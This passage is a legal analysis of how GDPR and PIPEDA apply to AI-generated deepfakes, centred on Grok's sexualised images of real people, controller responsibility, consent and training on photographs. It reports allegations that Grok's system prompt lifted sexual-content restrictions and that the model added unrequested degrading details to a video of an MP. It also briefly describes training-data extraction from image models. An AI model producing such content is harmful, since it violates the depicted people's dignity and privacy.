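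In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing the definition of personal data in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. Information would not have become personal data for an organisation merely because a later recipient could identify the person, which would have helped image companies considerably. A Council draft of 20 February 2026 removed the new definition, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October, which the Council announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026). Their position keeps the GDPR's existing definition and adds an amendment on pseudonymisation, as White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. The member states still have to negotiate with the European Parliament, so the existing definition remains the law for now.

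Chatzitheodorou explains in *It's all 'relative'* that, under the EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), the same data may also be anonymous for one organisation and personal for another, depending on the means each is reasonably likely to use to identify someone. The comment period on the draft ended on 30 October 2026.

### The source photograph, the output and the model

A photograph of a recognisable person is personal data as soon as a user uploads it. The law applies even if the company blocks the finished deepfake, because the company has already received and analysed the photograph. In its privacy policy, xAI acknowledges that it may collect personal information from users "whether it is the user's personal information or not", and it counts uploaded images and Grok's answers as user content. The Canadian commissioner relied on this policy in rejecting xAI's argument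 that only the user collects the information.

Photographs that a developer copies from the web for training are also personal data if they show identifiable people. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), a draft adopted for consultation on 7 July, confirm that the GDPR applies when private organisations scrape and store personal data from the web.

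A generated picture is personal data if it appears to show an identifiable person, whether the generator edited a photograph or started from text. The UK lawyers Tajuddin, Bell and Ludlam take a similar view in *ICO & Ofcom investigations into Grok*, where they write that personal data in AI-generated images may include a person's likeness, image, name and identity. The ICO opened formal investigations into Grok's processing of personal data on 3 February 2026.

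Whether the model itself contains personal data is more contentious. The model consists of numerical parameters adjusted during training, with no collection of pictures that someone could browse. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in July 2024 that large language models store no personal data, because they hold fragments of words and the statistical relationships between them. Five months later, the EDPB (2024) concluded more cautiously in Opinion 28/2024 that information from the training data may remain "absorbed" in the parameters, so regulators have to decide case by case whether a model is anonymous.

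Under the opinion, a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if two risks are insignificant for every person in the training data: that someone could extract the person's data directly from the model, and that ordinary queries could produce it, intentionally or not. In 2023, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed that the risk is real for image models by recovering near-identical copies of about a hundred training images from Stable Diffusion.

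A generator that can draw a recognisable picture of a politician from his name alone would be unlikely to meet this standard, because his photographs were almost certainly in the training data and a simple query produces his likeness. Blocking prompts that contain his name makes such queries less likely to succeed but leaves the model's parameters unchanged, and anyone who can download the model may be able to remove the filter. The EDPB therefore allows regulators to expect different levels of testing for a public model and for one that only employees can use.

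Models built to imitate one person are an easier case. Under the opinion, for example, a model fine-tuned on recordings of someone's voice to mimic it cannot be anonymous. The same reasoning should apply to the small add-on files that hobbyists train on photographs of one woman so that a general-purpose generator can reproduce her face. Anyone who shares such a file shares her personal data, even before anyone makes a picture with it.

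A developer that claims its model is anonymous needs evidence, such as records of how it selected and filtered the training data and the results of attempts to extract that data from the model. Passing a test shows only that the model resists the attacks tested. If a regulator can't confirm the claim from the documentation, it can find that the developer has failed its duty to demonstrate compliance.

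### When the picture is sensitive

Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits processing certain categories of personal data unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent. The categories include data about health, political opinions, religious beliefs, and sex life or sexual orientation, but the article doesn't mention nudity.

In *Russmedia*, the Court held that a claim about someone's sex life is sensitive data even if it is untrue. The Court also interprets the categories of sensitive data broadly, to include information that reveals something sensitive only by deduction. Woods concludes that non-consensual intimate images "clearly constitute sensitive personal data", though she adds that the category's limits may be less clear.

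That conclusion seems right for a generated picture of someone having sex, which gives false information about her sex life much as the advertisement did. The argument is less direct for a fake nude, but a viewer who believes the picture may infer that she undressed for a camera, and a court could well treat that as information about her sex life. The argument would be harder to make for a generated picture of her in an ordinary bikini. In the UK it is weaker for all three pictures, because British courts may take account of the judgment but don't have to follow it.

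The classification affects an operator's duties. The formal ruling reproduced in *CJEU Case C-492/23* (EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, 2025) requires the operator of an online marketplace to identify advertisements containing sensitive data before publishing them. If the advertiser is not the person the data is about, the operator must refuse publication unless the advertiser can show that person's explicit consent or another exception applies. How far these duties extend to social networks and chatbots depends on whether they are controllers.

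The Court's reasoning could also cover pictures with no sexual content. A fake photograph of a man praying in a mosque implies a religious belief, and one of a woman covered in bruises arguably conveys information about her health. *Russmedia* concerned only sex life, but it would be odd if the law protected people less against false claims about their religion.

PIPEDA has no closed list of sensitive data, so the Canadian commissioner had more freedom. He began with his office's guidance, which treats information about sex life as generally sensitive, and a joint resolution of privacy authorities that describes young people's information as particularly sensitive. He also found the pictures themselves deeply invasive because they show people in sexually explicit situations and "vulnerable states". This reasoning suits a fake nude better than Article 9 does, because it doesn't depend on what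 the picture implies about anyone's sex life. His further claim that such pictures disclose deeply personal physical characteristics is weaker, since an invented body discloses nothing about the real one.

### When a face image is biometric data

Article 9 also covers biometric data. Under the GDPR's recitals, which explain its provisions, a photograph, even of a face, counts as biometric data only when someone processes it by specific technical means that allow a person to be uniquely identified or authenticated. For example, a holiday picture in an album is not biometric data, but the numerical template that a facial recognition system makes from it is.

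Some image generators convert a face into a list of numbers to keep it recognisable while changing the rest of the picture, and some borrow a facial recognition model to do so. If those numbers could be used to distinguish the person from others, they are probably biometric data. But Article 9 covers biometric data only when the purpose is to identify someone uniquely. A tool that redraws a face usually has a different purpose, so editing a picture would not normally trigger this part of Article 9.

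Some safeguards use faces to identify people. For example, a company might compare each uploaded face with a database of celebrities, or ask for a selfie to confirm that users are editing pictures of themselves. The company may need an Article 9 exception for these checks even if it doesn't need one for the generator.

### Accuracy, and how to correct a fake

Article 5 of the GDPR requires personal data to be accurate. Controllers must take every reasonable step to erase or correct data that is inaccurate given their purposes for processing it.

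The only sensible ways to correct a fake picture are to delete it or to label it as generated. A wrong address can be rectified by replacing it with the right one, but the accurate version of a fake nude would be a real nude, which the depicted person does not want. A label may be enough for a harmless picture of a minister riding a dinosaur. It does little for a fake nude, because the picture can humiliate someone even when every viewer knows it is fake.

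Whether data is accurate also depends on the purpose of the processing. In *Nowak*, the Court explained that wrong exam answers are not inaccurate data, because they accurately record what the candidate knew. By the same logic, a company that keeps a restricted copy of a deepfake as evidence against the user who made it holds an accurate record of what that user did. The company could not use the same argument to keep the picture on public display.

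The EDPB recommends that controllers scrape training data from reliable sources, record the date and validate the data before use. These measures may stop a model from learning outdated facts about someone, but they can't prevent deepfakes, because a generator can turn an accurate photograph into a false picture.

Canada's findings against X Corp. and xAI relied on consent and appropriate purpose, not accuracy, although PIPEDA also has an accuracy principle. Accuracy is likely to be more useful to someone whose generated picture is neither intimate nor defamatory, such as a man shown at a political rally he never attended.

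### Five cases

If a user takes a colleague's holiday photo from her public account and has a generator undress her, the original photo and the generated picture are both her personal data, and the generated picture is probably sensitive. If the user had only replaced a grey sky with a blue one, both pictures would still be her personal data, but there would be little reason to complain. If the generator had given the woman an invented face, the original photo would still be her personal data, but the generated picture would no longer be about her unless a tattoo, a caption or the setting identified her.

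A picture of a politician generated from text alone is also fairly clearly personal data, because the prompt names him and the output appears to show him. A poor likeness does little to change this if his name appears beside the picture. The GDPR's definition has no exception for public figures, although their role matters when a court weighs privacy against freedom of expression. If the picture shows him at an extremist rally, it may also be sensitive data, because it implies a political opinion.

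An accidental lookalike is the hardest of the five cases. Suppose a user asks for "a friendly dentist" to illustrate a leaflet, and the result resembles a real dentist in Leeds. Resemblance alone is probably not enough to make the picture his personal data, because nothing about its content, purpose or effect connects it to him, and most faces resemble somebody's. That changes if the leaflet is about malpractice and circulates in Leeds, where his patients take the picture to be of him. The picture then affects an identifiable person, and the Canadian test of whether it appears to be about a specific individual also favours treating it as personal data. The company could hardly have known this in advance, but it can't claim ignorance after the dentist complains.

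A generated face is not personal data if it depicts no real person. The EDPB counts information that never related to an identifiable person as anonymous. The developer should still check that the face is not a near-copy of one in the training data, since a model can reproduce a real person's face without being asked to. A user can also turn an invented face into personal data by attaching a real person's name to it, for instance on a fake dating profile.

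The GDPR doesn't protect the dead, but it allows member states to make their own rules. Denmark applies data protection law for ten years after death. The UK's law covers only living people. Canada's PIPEDA doesn't exclude the dead, and it permits disclosure without consent twenty years after the person's death. A picture of a dead person can also be about someone living. If a generated video shows a dead man hitting his daughter, and she is alive and recognisable in it, the video is her personal data regardless of where or when he died.

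## Work out whether developer, platform or user is responsible

To make a sexualised picture with Grok, a user usually chooses a photograph and types an instruction. xAI's model then generates the picture, and X may publish it. xAI and X Corp. told the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada that the user was mainly responsible. The commissioner disagreed, but much of his reasoning depends on the fact that the companies run the generator themselves, so it does not apply to every way of making such a picture.

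### The companies' argument in Canada

X Corp. and xAI said that users "bear primary responsibility for the content that they generate". X Corp. argued that a person who instructs the @Grok account to make a picture initiates and determines any collection, use or disclosure of personal information. xAI argued that the person who typed the prompt is the one who collects, uses and discloses it. Both companies said that users do this for "personal" and "artistic" purposes, and that PIPEDA therefore didn't require the companies to obtain consent.

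It is reasonable to argue that the user is responsible, rather than the companies. Neither company chose the woman in the picture, and both said they never intended Grok to make sexualised pictures of real people. xAI's acceptable use policy prohibits pornographic depictions of a person's likeness. The user may know the woman and could ask her, while the companies usually have no idea who she is. Nobody thinks the maker of a photo editor collects every photograph its customers retouch. It would also be odd to regulate a pencil company because a man used its pencil to draw his neighbour for his own amusement, if privacy law does not regulate the man himself.

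The commissioner replied that PIPEDA applies because both companies handle personal information commercially. Users supply the photographs and prompts, but the companies collect them and enable their use through a tool they developed, host and offer commercially. He also quoted X Corp.'s privacy policy, under which the company collects posts and users' interactions with other people's content. He concluded that both companies are accountable for what Grok generates on their platforms.

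His reply is most convincing on collection. A conventional photo editor works on the customer's own computer, so its maker never receives the picture, but Grok's operators receive the photograph, alter it and send back the result. PIPEDA's exemptions don't help the companies much. The personal-purposes exemption applies only to individuals. The artistic-purposes exemption can cover an organisation, but only if it has no other purpose for the information, and xAI's sale of subscriptions suggests a commercial purpose.

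The commissioner's reasoning on disclosure is weaker, because he applied the same findings to both companies and to every version of Grok. With the standalone app, xAI can fairly argue that the user discloses the picture by choosing to share it. That argument is much harder to make for the @Grok account, which xAI operates. xAI told the commissioner that the account is "in many ways" like any other user account on X, which would make xAI the user who posts the pictures.

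Users can also be responsible for the images they generate. In July 2026, xAI sued a South Carolina user, accusing him of making child sexual abuse material with Grok, as Stanciuc reports in *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* (2026). A court could find him liable without ruling on xAI's own duties.

### Controllers, joint controllers and processors

Under the GDPR, organisations that jointly decide why and how to process personal data share responsibility for it as joint controllers. They must agree who does what, but the person depicted can enforce her rights against any of them. If more than one is responsible for the damage, she can claim full compensation from any one of them, which can then recover the others' shares from them.

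A processor handles data on a controller's behalf. It has fewer duties than a controller, mainly to keep the data secure and follow the controller's instructions. If it starts deciding what the data is for, it becomes a controller. Regulators judge a company's role by what it does, even if a contract calls it a processor. Under the EDPB's guidelines, the controller decides the essential points, such as whose data to use, how long to keep it and who may see it. It can leave technical details, such as the choice of software, to the processor.

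The Court of Justice has interpreted "controller" broadly. In *Wirtschaftsakademie* (2018), it held that a business with a Facebook page was a joint controller of the page's visitor statistics, even though the business never saw the underlying data. In *Fashion ID* (2019), a clothing retailer had put Facebook's "Like" button on its website. The court held that the retailer was jointly responsible for collecting visitors' data and sending it to Facebook, but not for what Facebook did with it afterwards. A company can therefore be responsible for generating a picture without being responsible for everything someone later does with it on other websites.

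On this approach, the user does not seem to determine everything. The user decides to make an image undressing a particular colleague, but xAI decided to offer picture editing, accept photographs of strangers, and have the @Grok account post its results in public.

### The household exemption

The GDPR does not apply to an individual's "purely personal or household activity". Courts interpret this exemption narrowly. In *Lindqvist* (2003), a Swedish church volunteer could not rely on it because an indefinite number of people could read the web page on which she had described her colleagues.

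Someone who makes a fake nude of a colleague and keeps it on his phone is probably covered by the GDPR's household exemption. If he posts it on a public account, he loses the exemption and becomes a controller. Sharing such an image in a chat group of thirty classmates is a less clear case, and a court might well decide that the group is too large and too loosely connected for the exemption to apply. Criminal law can apply in all three cases.

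The exemption doesn't extend to companies. Recital 18 of the GDPR confirms that the regulation still applies to controllers and processors that provide the means for someone's household activity. The EDPB's *Statement on Smart glasses* (2026), adopted on 13 October, is a useful comparison. Someone wearing smart glasses decides where to look and what to ask, and the camera captures strangers who haven't agreed to it.

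The EDPB accepts that a wearer of smart glasses who shares a photo only with a relative or friend is exempt. But it says the provider of the glasses' AI functions may be a controller when it analyses a camera image to answer the wearer's question. Such a controller "should not rely on the users' actions" to meet its own duties, such as informing the people in view.

An image generator's operator is in much the same position when it analyses an uploaded photograph of a stranger to carry out a prompt. If anything, it is more involved, because it also produces a new picture of that person. However, the EDPB describes its statement as preliminary, and the statement concerns recording people rather than digitally undressing them. A company could therefore dispute how far the comparison goes, but it would be unwise to assume that a clause making users responsible for consent discharges the company's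 own duties.

### What *Russmedia* means for platforms

In *Russmedia*, the case about the false advertisement for sexual services, the Court of Justice considered whether a platform is responsible for personal data that its users post. Russmedia removed the advertisement within an hour of the woman's request, but other websites had already copied it, according to the Court's press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-492/23* (2025). A Romanian court awarded her €7,000, but an appeal court ruled for Russmedia, which it regarded as a mere host.

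The Court of Justice held that Russmedia was a joint controller with the anonymous advertiser. Woods explains that a company can be a controller if it influences the processing for its own purposes and so helps decide why and how it happens. Russmedia didn't write the advertisement, but it made it available to the public, let people advertise anonymously and set the terms for distributing advertisements. Its conditions of use also let it copy, modify and pass on users' content. Joint controllers don't have to make decisions together, and their shares of responsibility can differ.

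Russmedia could not avoid these duties by relying on the EU rule that shields hosts from liability for their users' content. That rule has since moved to the Digital Services Act, which describes its relationship to the GDPR differently, and Woods is unsure whether the difference would change the outcome.

Lawyers disagree about how far the ruling extends beyond online marketplaces. A commentary on LexBlog warns against overstating its reach, because Russmedia's unusually broad rights over users' content and the design of its marketplace seem to have been decisive. Woods reads the Court as listing alternative factors, any one of which might be enough, and notes that many other services have similarly broad terms. Greenberg Traurig's *CJEU's Russmedia Decision Expands Platform Controller Duties Under GDPR* describes the judgment as a consistent combination of existing principles, with no fundamentally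 new one.

The broader reading seems safer for a social network, which typically accepts anonymous accounts, takes a wide licence over posts and decides how to promote them. Tech Policy Press' *Seven Arguments for Limiting Russmedia's Reach in European Courts* argues for a narrow reading, but still warns that most platforms would be taking "a significant gamble" by acting as if the ruling did not apply to them.

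Jahangir (2026), in *Dutch Court Orders X, Grok to Stop AI-generated Sexual Abuse Content*, argues that the Grok case goes further than *Russmedia* because Russmedia hosted what someone else had written, while Grok generates the content itself. This is a good point, since a company that makes a picture has more influence over it than one that only displays it. Even without *Russmedia*, the generator's operator would struggle to use the hosting rule, because the rule protects the storage of information that users provide, and the finished picture comes at least partly from the operator's own model.

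Jahangir is less persuasive when she writes that the Dutch court applied the same logic as *Russmedia*. The Amsterdam District Court's *Interim Judgement* (2026) of 26 March does not cite that case. Offlimits, a Dutch foundation that combats online sexual abuse, had asked for an order against xAI and two X companies. The judge described xAI and X's Irish company as controllers only when deciding whether the Dutch courts had jurisdiction, and relied on the companies' own privacy policies for that description.

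The defendants argued that the user makes the picture and "uses Grok as a tool". The judge answered that this did not prevent an injunction, because xAI controls what Grok can do and is therefore the appropriate party to stop it from making unlawful pictures. The judge left open whether xAI is independently liable for those pictures alongside the users. The judge also barred the X companies from offering Grok on X while xAI was in breach of the order, because the two are so closely integrated that pictures made with Grok are easy to share on X.

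### Four ways to offer a generator

Who is responsible for a picture can depend on how the user gets access to the generator. The table shows who is likely to be responsible under the GDPR for making and sharing a picture of a real person. It does not cover how the developer trained the model.

| Set-up | Developer | Platform or business | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot replying publicly on a social network | Controller | Probably joint controller | Controller, because the reply is public |
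| Standalone app | Controller | None involved | Usually exempt until they publish |
| Business using a developer's interface | Often a processor | Controller | Usually exempt until they publish |
| Model downloaded and run at home | Usually neither | None involved | Usually exempt until they publish |

The @Grok account is the clearest case for shared responsibility. The user asks for the picture in a public thread, xAI makes it and posts it from its own account, and X displays it. In Europe, the Irish company X Internet Unlimited Company operates the platform, not X Corp. X built Grok into its service much as the retailer in *Fashion ID* built the "Like" button into its website, which counts against any argument that X only hosts xAI's posts. The Irish regulator has directed its inquiry at the platform and will examine whether X complied with the GDPR when such pictures were created and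 posted there, PBS reported in *Musk's Grok chatbot faces EU privacy investigation over sexualized deepfake images*.

If the user of a standalone app never shows the picture to anyone, the household exemption probably covers the user, which leaves the company as the only party with duties under the GDPR. The company could claim to be the user's processor, but this would be difficult for xAI because its European privacy policy names it as the controller for people in the Netherlands, according to the Amsterdam District Court. If the user later posts the picture on another network, the user is responsible for posting it, and that network may be too. xAI would remain responsible for generating it.

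It is not always clear which of the two arrangements applies. The "Edit Image" button on X sent people to Grok's own website, where they could download the edited image or post it back to X. X supplied the photograph and the button, and xAI did the editing. Under *Fashion ID*, X could be jointly responsible for sending the photograph to Grok even if the user never posted the result.

A business can also add a generator to its own product through an API, an interface that lets its software send requests to the developer's model. Suppose a dating company adds a generator to its app so that members can change the background of their profile photos. The company decides what the feature is for, which photos it accepts and who sees the results, so it is the controller. A developer that only carries out the company's requests is probably its processor, but if the developer keeps the photos to train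 its next model, it becomes a controller for that purpose.

The app's operator may then be responsible for nude pictures from a model it cannot inspect. The operator chooses whether to let members type free instructions, but the developer may have decided which instructions the model refuses. If the developer won't let the operator change those settings, the operator can reasonably argue that the developer is a controller too. No court seems to have settled this for image generators, so a careful operator would test the interface before relying on it and get the developer's obligations in writing.

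Canadian law is also unsettled here. xAI sells access to Grok through an API, but the commissioner mentioned this only as a source of revenue when establishing his jurisdiction. The lawyer Samra reads the commissioner's findings as a lesson for organisations that integrate generative AI as well as those that develop it. That seems sensible, because a business that offers the tool to its customers also collects their photographs in the course of commercial activity. Grok was in this position at first, because its image feature ran on another company's model from August to December 2024.

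### Models that people run at home

Some developers publish their model's weights. Anyone with a suitable computer can download them and then generate pictures without an account or an internet connection. The developer never receives the user's photographs, prompts or results. The Canadian commissioner held xAI accountable mainly because it hosted the tool and collected what users put into it. Those reasons would not apply to a developer that only publishes weights.

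Recital 18 leaves this gap open because it covers companies that provide the means for household activities only if they are controllers or processors, and a developer that handles none of the user's data will usually be neither. Under another recital, the makers of products should be "encouraged" to take data protection into account, which is not a duty. If the user keeps the picture private, probably nobody has duties under the GDPR for making it. That would leave the depicted woman with no one to send an erasure request to and the regulator with no one to fine. PIPEDA has much the same effect because it excludes individuals who act for purely personal purposes.

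The developer is still responsible for the photographs in its training data, and may also be responsible for distributing the weights if they contain personal data. Neither duty is much help to someone whose photograph was never in the training data and who appears in a generated image only because a neighbour gave their photograph to a model running on his own computer.

Someone who publishes a model or add-on built specifically to undress people in photographs could arguably be a joint controller. In *IAB Europe* (2024), the Court of Justice held that an advertising trade body could be a joint controller, even without access to the data, because it had set the rules its members followed when processing it. Such a publisher has arguably also decided what the processing is for. But the publisher cannot control what people do with the file after downloading it, whereas the trade body could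 enforce its rules. The argument is weaker still against the developer of a general-purpose model.

Data protection law applies again once the user publishes the picture. The user then becomes a controller, and under *Russmedia* the website that displays the picture may be one as well. In practice, the user can be hard to find. xAI may be able to link a picture made with Grok to an account, but a developer has no such record when the picture is made on a home computer. The depicted person may get further by pursuing the website.

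Other laws partly cover what data protection law leaves out. In England and Wales, the offence of creating an intimate image applies even to someone working alone at home. The EU AI Act exempts people who use AI for purely personal purposes, but its exemption for open-source systems doesn't extend to prohibited ones. The EU nudification ban could therefore apply to someone who supplies a free undressing program. It is less clear whether the ban could apply to model weights published on their own, because it covers AI systems and a model is only one component of a system.

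### Jess Asato's claim against xAI

British MP Jess Asato is asking the High Court in London to hold xAI responsible for pictures of her that users made with Grok. She filed the claim on 3 June 2026 and wants to establish that companies can be liable for the design of their AI systems, according to AP's *UK lawmaker says she is suing Elon Musk's company* (2026). xAI has changed its name twice since the pictures appeared and is now SpaceX Super Intelligence (SpaceXSI).

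On 6 January, Asato criticised the use of AI to undress women. From about 11 January, users prompted Grok to make sexualised pictures of her. One video, which started from a television interview she had given, showed men drugging her and preparing to assault her.

JURIST's *UK lawmaker suing Musk's xAI to stop Grok generating sexualized images* (2026) reports two legal grounds for Asato's claim. One is misuse of private information, a civil wrong that depends on whether she had a reasonable expectation of privacy. The other is breach of the UK GDPR, including its rules on lawful processing, sensitive data, the right to object and data protection by design. These duties fall on controllers, and Asato says xAI was the controller both for designing, training and instructing Grok and for the images it published.

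Her evidence includes Grok's system prompt, the instructions that xAI gives the model before any user types anything. Her lawyers say xAI used it to tell Grok that it had "no restrictions on adult sexual content" and should "assume good intent". They also say the video contained details that no user had requested, such as the men pulling up her clothing.

Asato wants damages and a declaration that xAI acted unlawfully. On 28 July she also announced that she was seeking a compliance order under section 167 of the Data Protection Act 2018, which lets a court tell a controller or its processor what to do. The order would require xAI to delete every copy of the pictures, stop training on her data and take "effective and permanent technical measures" so that Grok can't generate images of her. The word "permanent" could cause difficulty, because xAI argued in Amsterdam that guaranteeing complete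 compliance is technically impossible.

The company denies liability in a defence dated 29 October, according to Claims Journal's *Musk's SpaceXSI Denies Liability in UK Lawmaker's Over Grok Images Suit* (2026). It says it removed the pictures that broke its terms, including the video, and argues that reasonable viewers would recognise the rest as fictitious and implausible, so Asato has no reasonable expectation of privacy in them. Her solicitor told Computer Weekly that making an image look exactly like someone in order to degrade her does misuse her private information.

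English law gives some support to both sides. In *McKennitt v Ash* (2006), the Court of Appeal held that information can be private whether it is true or false, so the company can't win merely by showing that the pictures are fake. But that case concerned claims that readers might believe, and the company says nobody would believe these pictures.

On data protection, the company argues among other things that it "did not determine the content of the relevant users' prompts". That may be true, but deciding why and how to process someone's data can involve much more than writing a prompt. Russmedia did not write the advertisement either. The High Court doesn't have to follow *Russmedia*, but Asato should still be able to rely on the older EU judgments in *Fashion ID* and *Wirtschaftsakademie* because, as Woods notes, the UK has not brought into force the provisions that would stop such judgments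 from binding its courts.

How Grok handled the prompts may matter more than any of these precedents. Asato says the company admits that it rewrote users' requests to add graphic details and published the results from an account it controls. If the court accepts this, the company determined part of the content, and it will be hard to describe the pictures as the users' work alone. The company also opposes the compliance order, and the High Court has not yet ruled on the claim.

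## Establish consent or another lawful ground

An organisation responsible for a generated picture needs a legal justification for using the depicted person's information. Under PIPEDA, this is normally that person's consent, and the organisation's purpose must also be one that a reasonable person would consider appropriate. The GDPR offers six lawful grounds, including consent.

A user can't consent for someone else. A user who accepts xAI's terms agrees to the company's use of their own information, but not of a colleague's photograph. The company also can't rely on its contract with the user, because the GDPR's contract ground applies only if the person whose data the company uses is a party to the contract.

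### Express consent under Canadian law

PIPEDA accepts implied consent in some circumstances. Under the guidelines of the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, an organisation must generally obtain express consent if the information is sensitive, if the person would not reasonably expect the use, or if the use creates a meaningful residual risk of significant harm. Any one of these conditions is enough to trigger the requirement, although *A Grok and a Hard Place*, a summary by the law firm Torkin Manes, reads as if all three were necessary.

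The commissioner found that sexualised deepfakes met all three conditions. He had already classed them as sensitive. He reasoned that people post photographs for unrelated purposes, such as showing relatives a holiday, or appear in photographs somebody else posted, and would not expect a stranger to turn these into sexualised deepfakes and spread them. He also found that the deepfakes create a real risk of significant harm.

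The companies acknowledged that no version of Grok had a process for obtaining consent from the people depicted in its images.

The commissioner did not decide what kind of consent other pictures need. Replacing the grey sky in a photo of a friend does not obviously meet any of the three conditions, so implied consent might be enough. A fabricated video of a councillor taking a bribe probably meets the second and third, so it would need express consent even though it contains no nudity.

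### The test of appropriate purpose

Consent alone is not enough under PIPEDA, because section 5(3) also limits organisations to purposes that a reasonable person would consider appropriate. The commissioner applied four factors from *Turner v. Telus*, a Federal Court case about a company that recorded its employees' voice prints.

| Factor | Finding on Grok |
|---|---|
| Sensitivity of the information | High |
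| Legitimate business need | Yes for an image generator, but not for one that allows non-consensual sexualised deepfakes |
| Less invasive means | Available at comparable cost and with comparable benefits |
| Proportionality | Harm and loss of privacy significantly outweighed the benefits to the companies |

Whether there is a business need depends largely on how one describes the purpose. xAI and X Corp. said their purposes were to provide AI services and a social platform. The commissioner instead assessed an image generation service "capable of" producing sexualised deepfakes. Almost any general-purpose generator can do that without safeguards, so in practice he is testing how well the company prevents such pictures. That seems sensible, but it doesn't settle how rare they must become before the purpose is appropriate.

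The finding on less invasive means has the weakest support. The commissioner thought the companies could have built in robust safeguards before launch, but he gave no figures for what these would have cost. xAI introduced new restrictions within about two weeks of learning of the problem, which suggests it could have done so earlier. However, the commissioner judged those restrictions insufficient, so they don't show that effective ones were available at a comparable cost.

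To assess proportionality, he weighed the risk of harm and the lack of a consent process or effective safeguards against the benefits of the service.

### When a company cannot verify consent

A general-purpose service cannot easily tell whether the woman in an uploaded photograph has consented. The commissioner conceded that checking might be "difficult or even impractical" on a social network like X or a freely accessible chatbot. He also noted that Grok's terms didn't seem to prohibit consensual sexualised deepfakes, and that some people might in theory agree to appear in one.

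He nevertheless held that operational difficulties do not reduce a company's obligations, particularly when the company created them and the harm is significant. X Corp. and xAI had chosen how to design and release the tool. His office had previously expected pornography websites to have rigorous measures ensuring that everyone depicted in user-generated content knows about it and consents.

If a company doesn't verify consent, and probably can't, the commissioner expects it to prevent Grok from making any sexualised deepfakes. The simplest way is to refuse every request for a sexualised picture of a real person, including requests from adults who want one of themselves. That seems an acceptable loss on a general-purpose service, since a specialist service could check who its customers are.

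Safeguards do not supply the missing consent. The commissioner considered them when he assessed the companies' purpose, so an image that gets past a good filter may still breach the consent principle. He didn't say whether a company with excellent filters would be in breach each time one failed.

### Legitimate interests and ordinary pictures

Under the GDPR, a company can use personal data without consent if it needs the data to pursue a legitimate interest and the interests or rights of the people concerned do not override that interest. According to the EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2024* (2024) on legitimate interests, this ground is neither a last resort nor an automatic choice. *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), from Ireland's Data Protection Commission, calls the analysis of these conditions a legitimate interests assessment and gives particular weight to children.

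Suppose a user uploads a photograph of herself with two friends and asks for a beach in the background.

1. The company's interest is in offering an editing tool. The interest must be lawful, clearly stated and real, and this one is.
2. The company must analyse the whole photograph, friends included, to replace the background. It does not need to keep the photograph afterwards or train a model on it, so those uses would need their own justification.
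3. The edit has little effect on the friends and would hardly surprise them, so their interests are unlikely to override the company's.

If a user asks an image generator to undress a friend, the company cannot rely on legitimate interests as its lawful ground. Where making such a picture is a crime, the interest isn't lawful, and elsewhere the friend's rights easily outweigh it.

The company must make this assessment for the whole feature before it receives any requests. It can't claim that users only change backgrounds if the tool accepts any instruction, so its justification for allowing harmless edits depends partly on how well it blocks harmful ones. A friend can also object to the use of her photograph, and the company must then stop using it unless it has compelling grounds to continue.

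### Public photographs

Making a photograph public affects what uses the person in it can expect, but it doesn't amount to consent. The EDPB makes this point about web scraping in its draft guidelines, and adds that a website's failure to block scrapers isn't consent either. People who make their own data visible to everyone are generally more likely to expect others to use it, though not for every purpose. Under the draft, public availability counts for less if the website forbids scraping or somebody else posted the data.

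A woman with a public Instagram account might therefore expect strangers to look at her holiday photographs, and perhaps a search engine to copy them, but she would not expect an app to use them to make fake nude images of her.

Canadian law exempts "publicly available" information from its consent requirement, but only if the information comes from listed sources, such as telephone directories and some publications. In 2021 the federal commissioner and three provincial counterparts rejected Clearview AI's argument that this exception covered photographs it had copied from social media. An Alberta court held in 2025 that the province's equivalent restriction violated freedom of expression, so the narrow reading of the exception is now less secure.

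### Stricter conditions for sensitive pictures

A company that relies on legitimate interest also needs one of the exceptions in Article 9 of the GDPR to process sensitive data, which probably includes fake nudes. For a sexualised picture, the only realistic exception is the depicted person's explicit consent. That consent must be informed, specific and freely given, and the company must be able to prove it.

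Another exception covers data that people have "manifestly made public" themselves. It would not cover a fake nude, because the woman shown has not published that picture, whatever else she has published. In *Schrems v Meta* (2024), the Court of Justice held that a man's mention of his sexual orientation at a public event did not authorise Meta to use other data about his orientation. A performer who posts real nudes has a similar argument against someone who generates fake ones of her.

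### Grounds for training on photographs of people

Developers need a separate lawful ground for training, which happens before any user asks for an image. The EDPB says consent "would most probably not be an applicable legal basis" for scraping, because developers have no direct relationship with the people whose data they collect and often can't identify them. That usually leaves legitimate interests. CIPL (2025), a think tank whose members include many large technology companies, says this is often the most appropriate ground for AI training.

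Companies already rely on legitimate interests to train AI models. X did so in 2024 to train Grok on European users' data, according to Kelly and O'Shea, with sharing switched on by default until X added an opt-out. LexisNexis (2025) reports that LinkedIn narrowed its training plans after recommendations from the Irish regulator and added safeguards for minors. The regulator did not formally approve the result. In Germany, the Higher Regional Court of Cologne refused in May 2025 to stop Meta from training on public Facebook and Instagram posts.

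The Irish regulator can review whether developers apply the balancing test correctly, according to one of its commissioners (Newman, 2026, *AI models must apply 'balancing test' for GDPR reviews on legal basis*).

The closest example to an image generator in the EDPB's draft scraping guidelines is a voice generator. In the example, a company collects many public voice recordings to build and sell the tool, and takes no extra measures to protect the recordings or limit malicious reuse. The EDPB concludes that the company can't rely on legitimate interests. The same should be true of a company that trains on faces, especially as the draft counts deepfakes among the harms to weigh.

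The draft also describes a text generator that would generally pass the balancing test. Its developer uses only freely accessible material that people clearly made public themselves, limits how much the model memorises, restricts problematic outputs and makes it easier for people to exercise their rights. The developer of an image generator could take most of the same measures. It could also skip websites used mainly by minors and let people opt out before it collects anything. However, measures that the GDPR already requires don't count as extra protection in the balancing test.

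Any large collection of photographs will include some sensitive ones, such as pictures of hospital patients. For these, the EDPB draws on *GC and Others* (2019), a Court of Justice ruling on search engines, which applied the ban on sensitive data only within the operator's "responsibilities, powers and capabilities". That may help a developer that collects sensitive data incidentally, but it would still have to filter its sources, delete sensitive data once identified, test whether anyone can extract it from the model, and monitor outputs. A developer that deliberately scrapes pornography to teach a model what naked bodies look like would struggle to argue that the collection is incidental.

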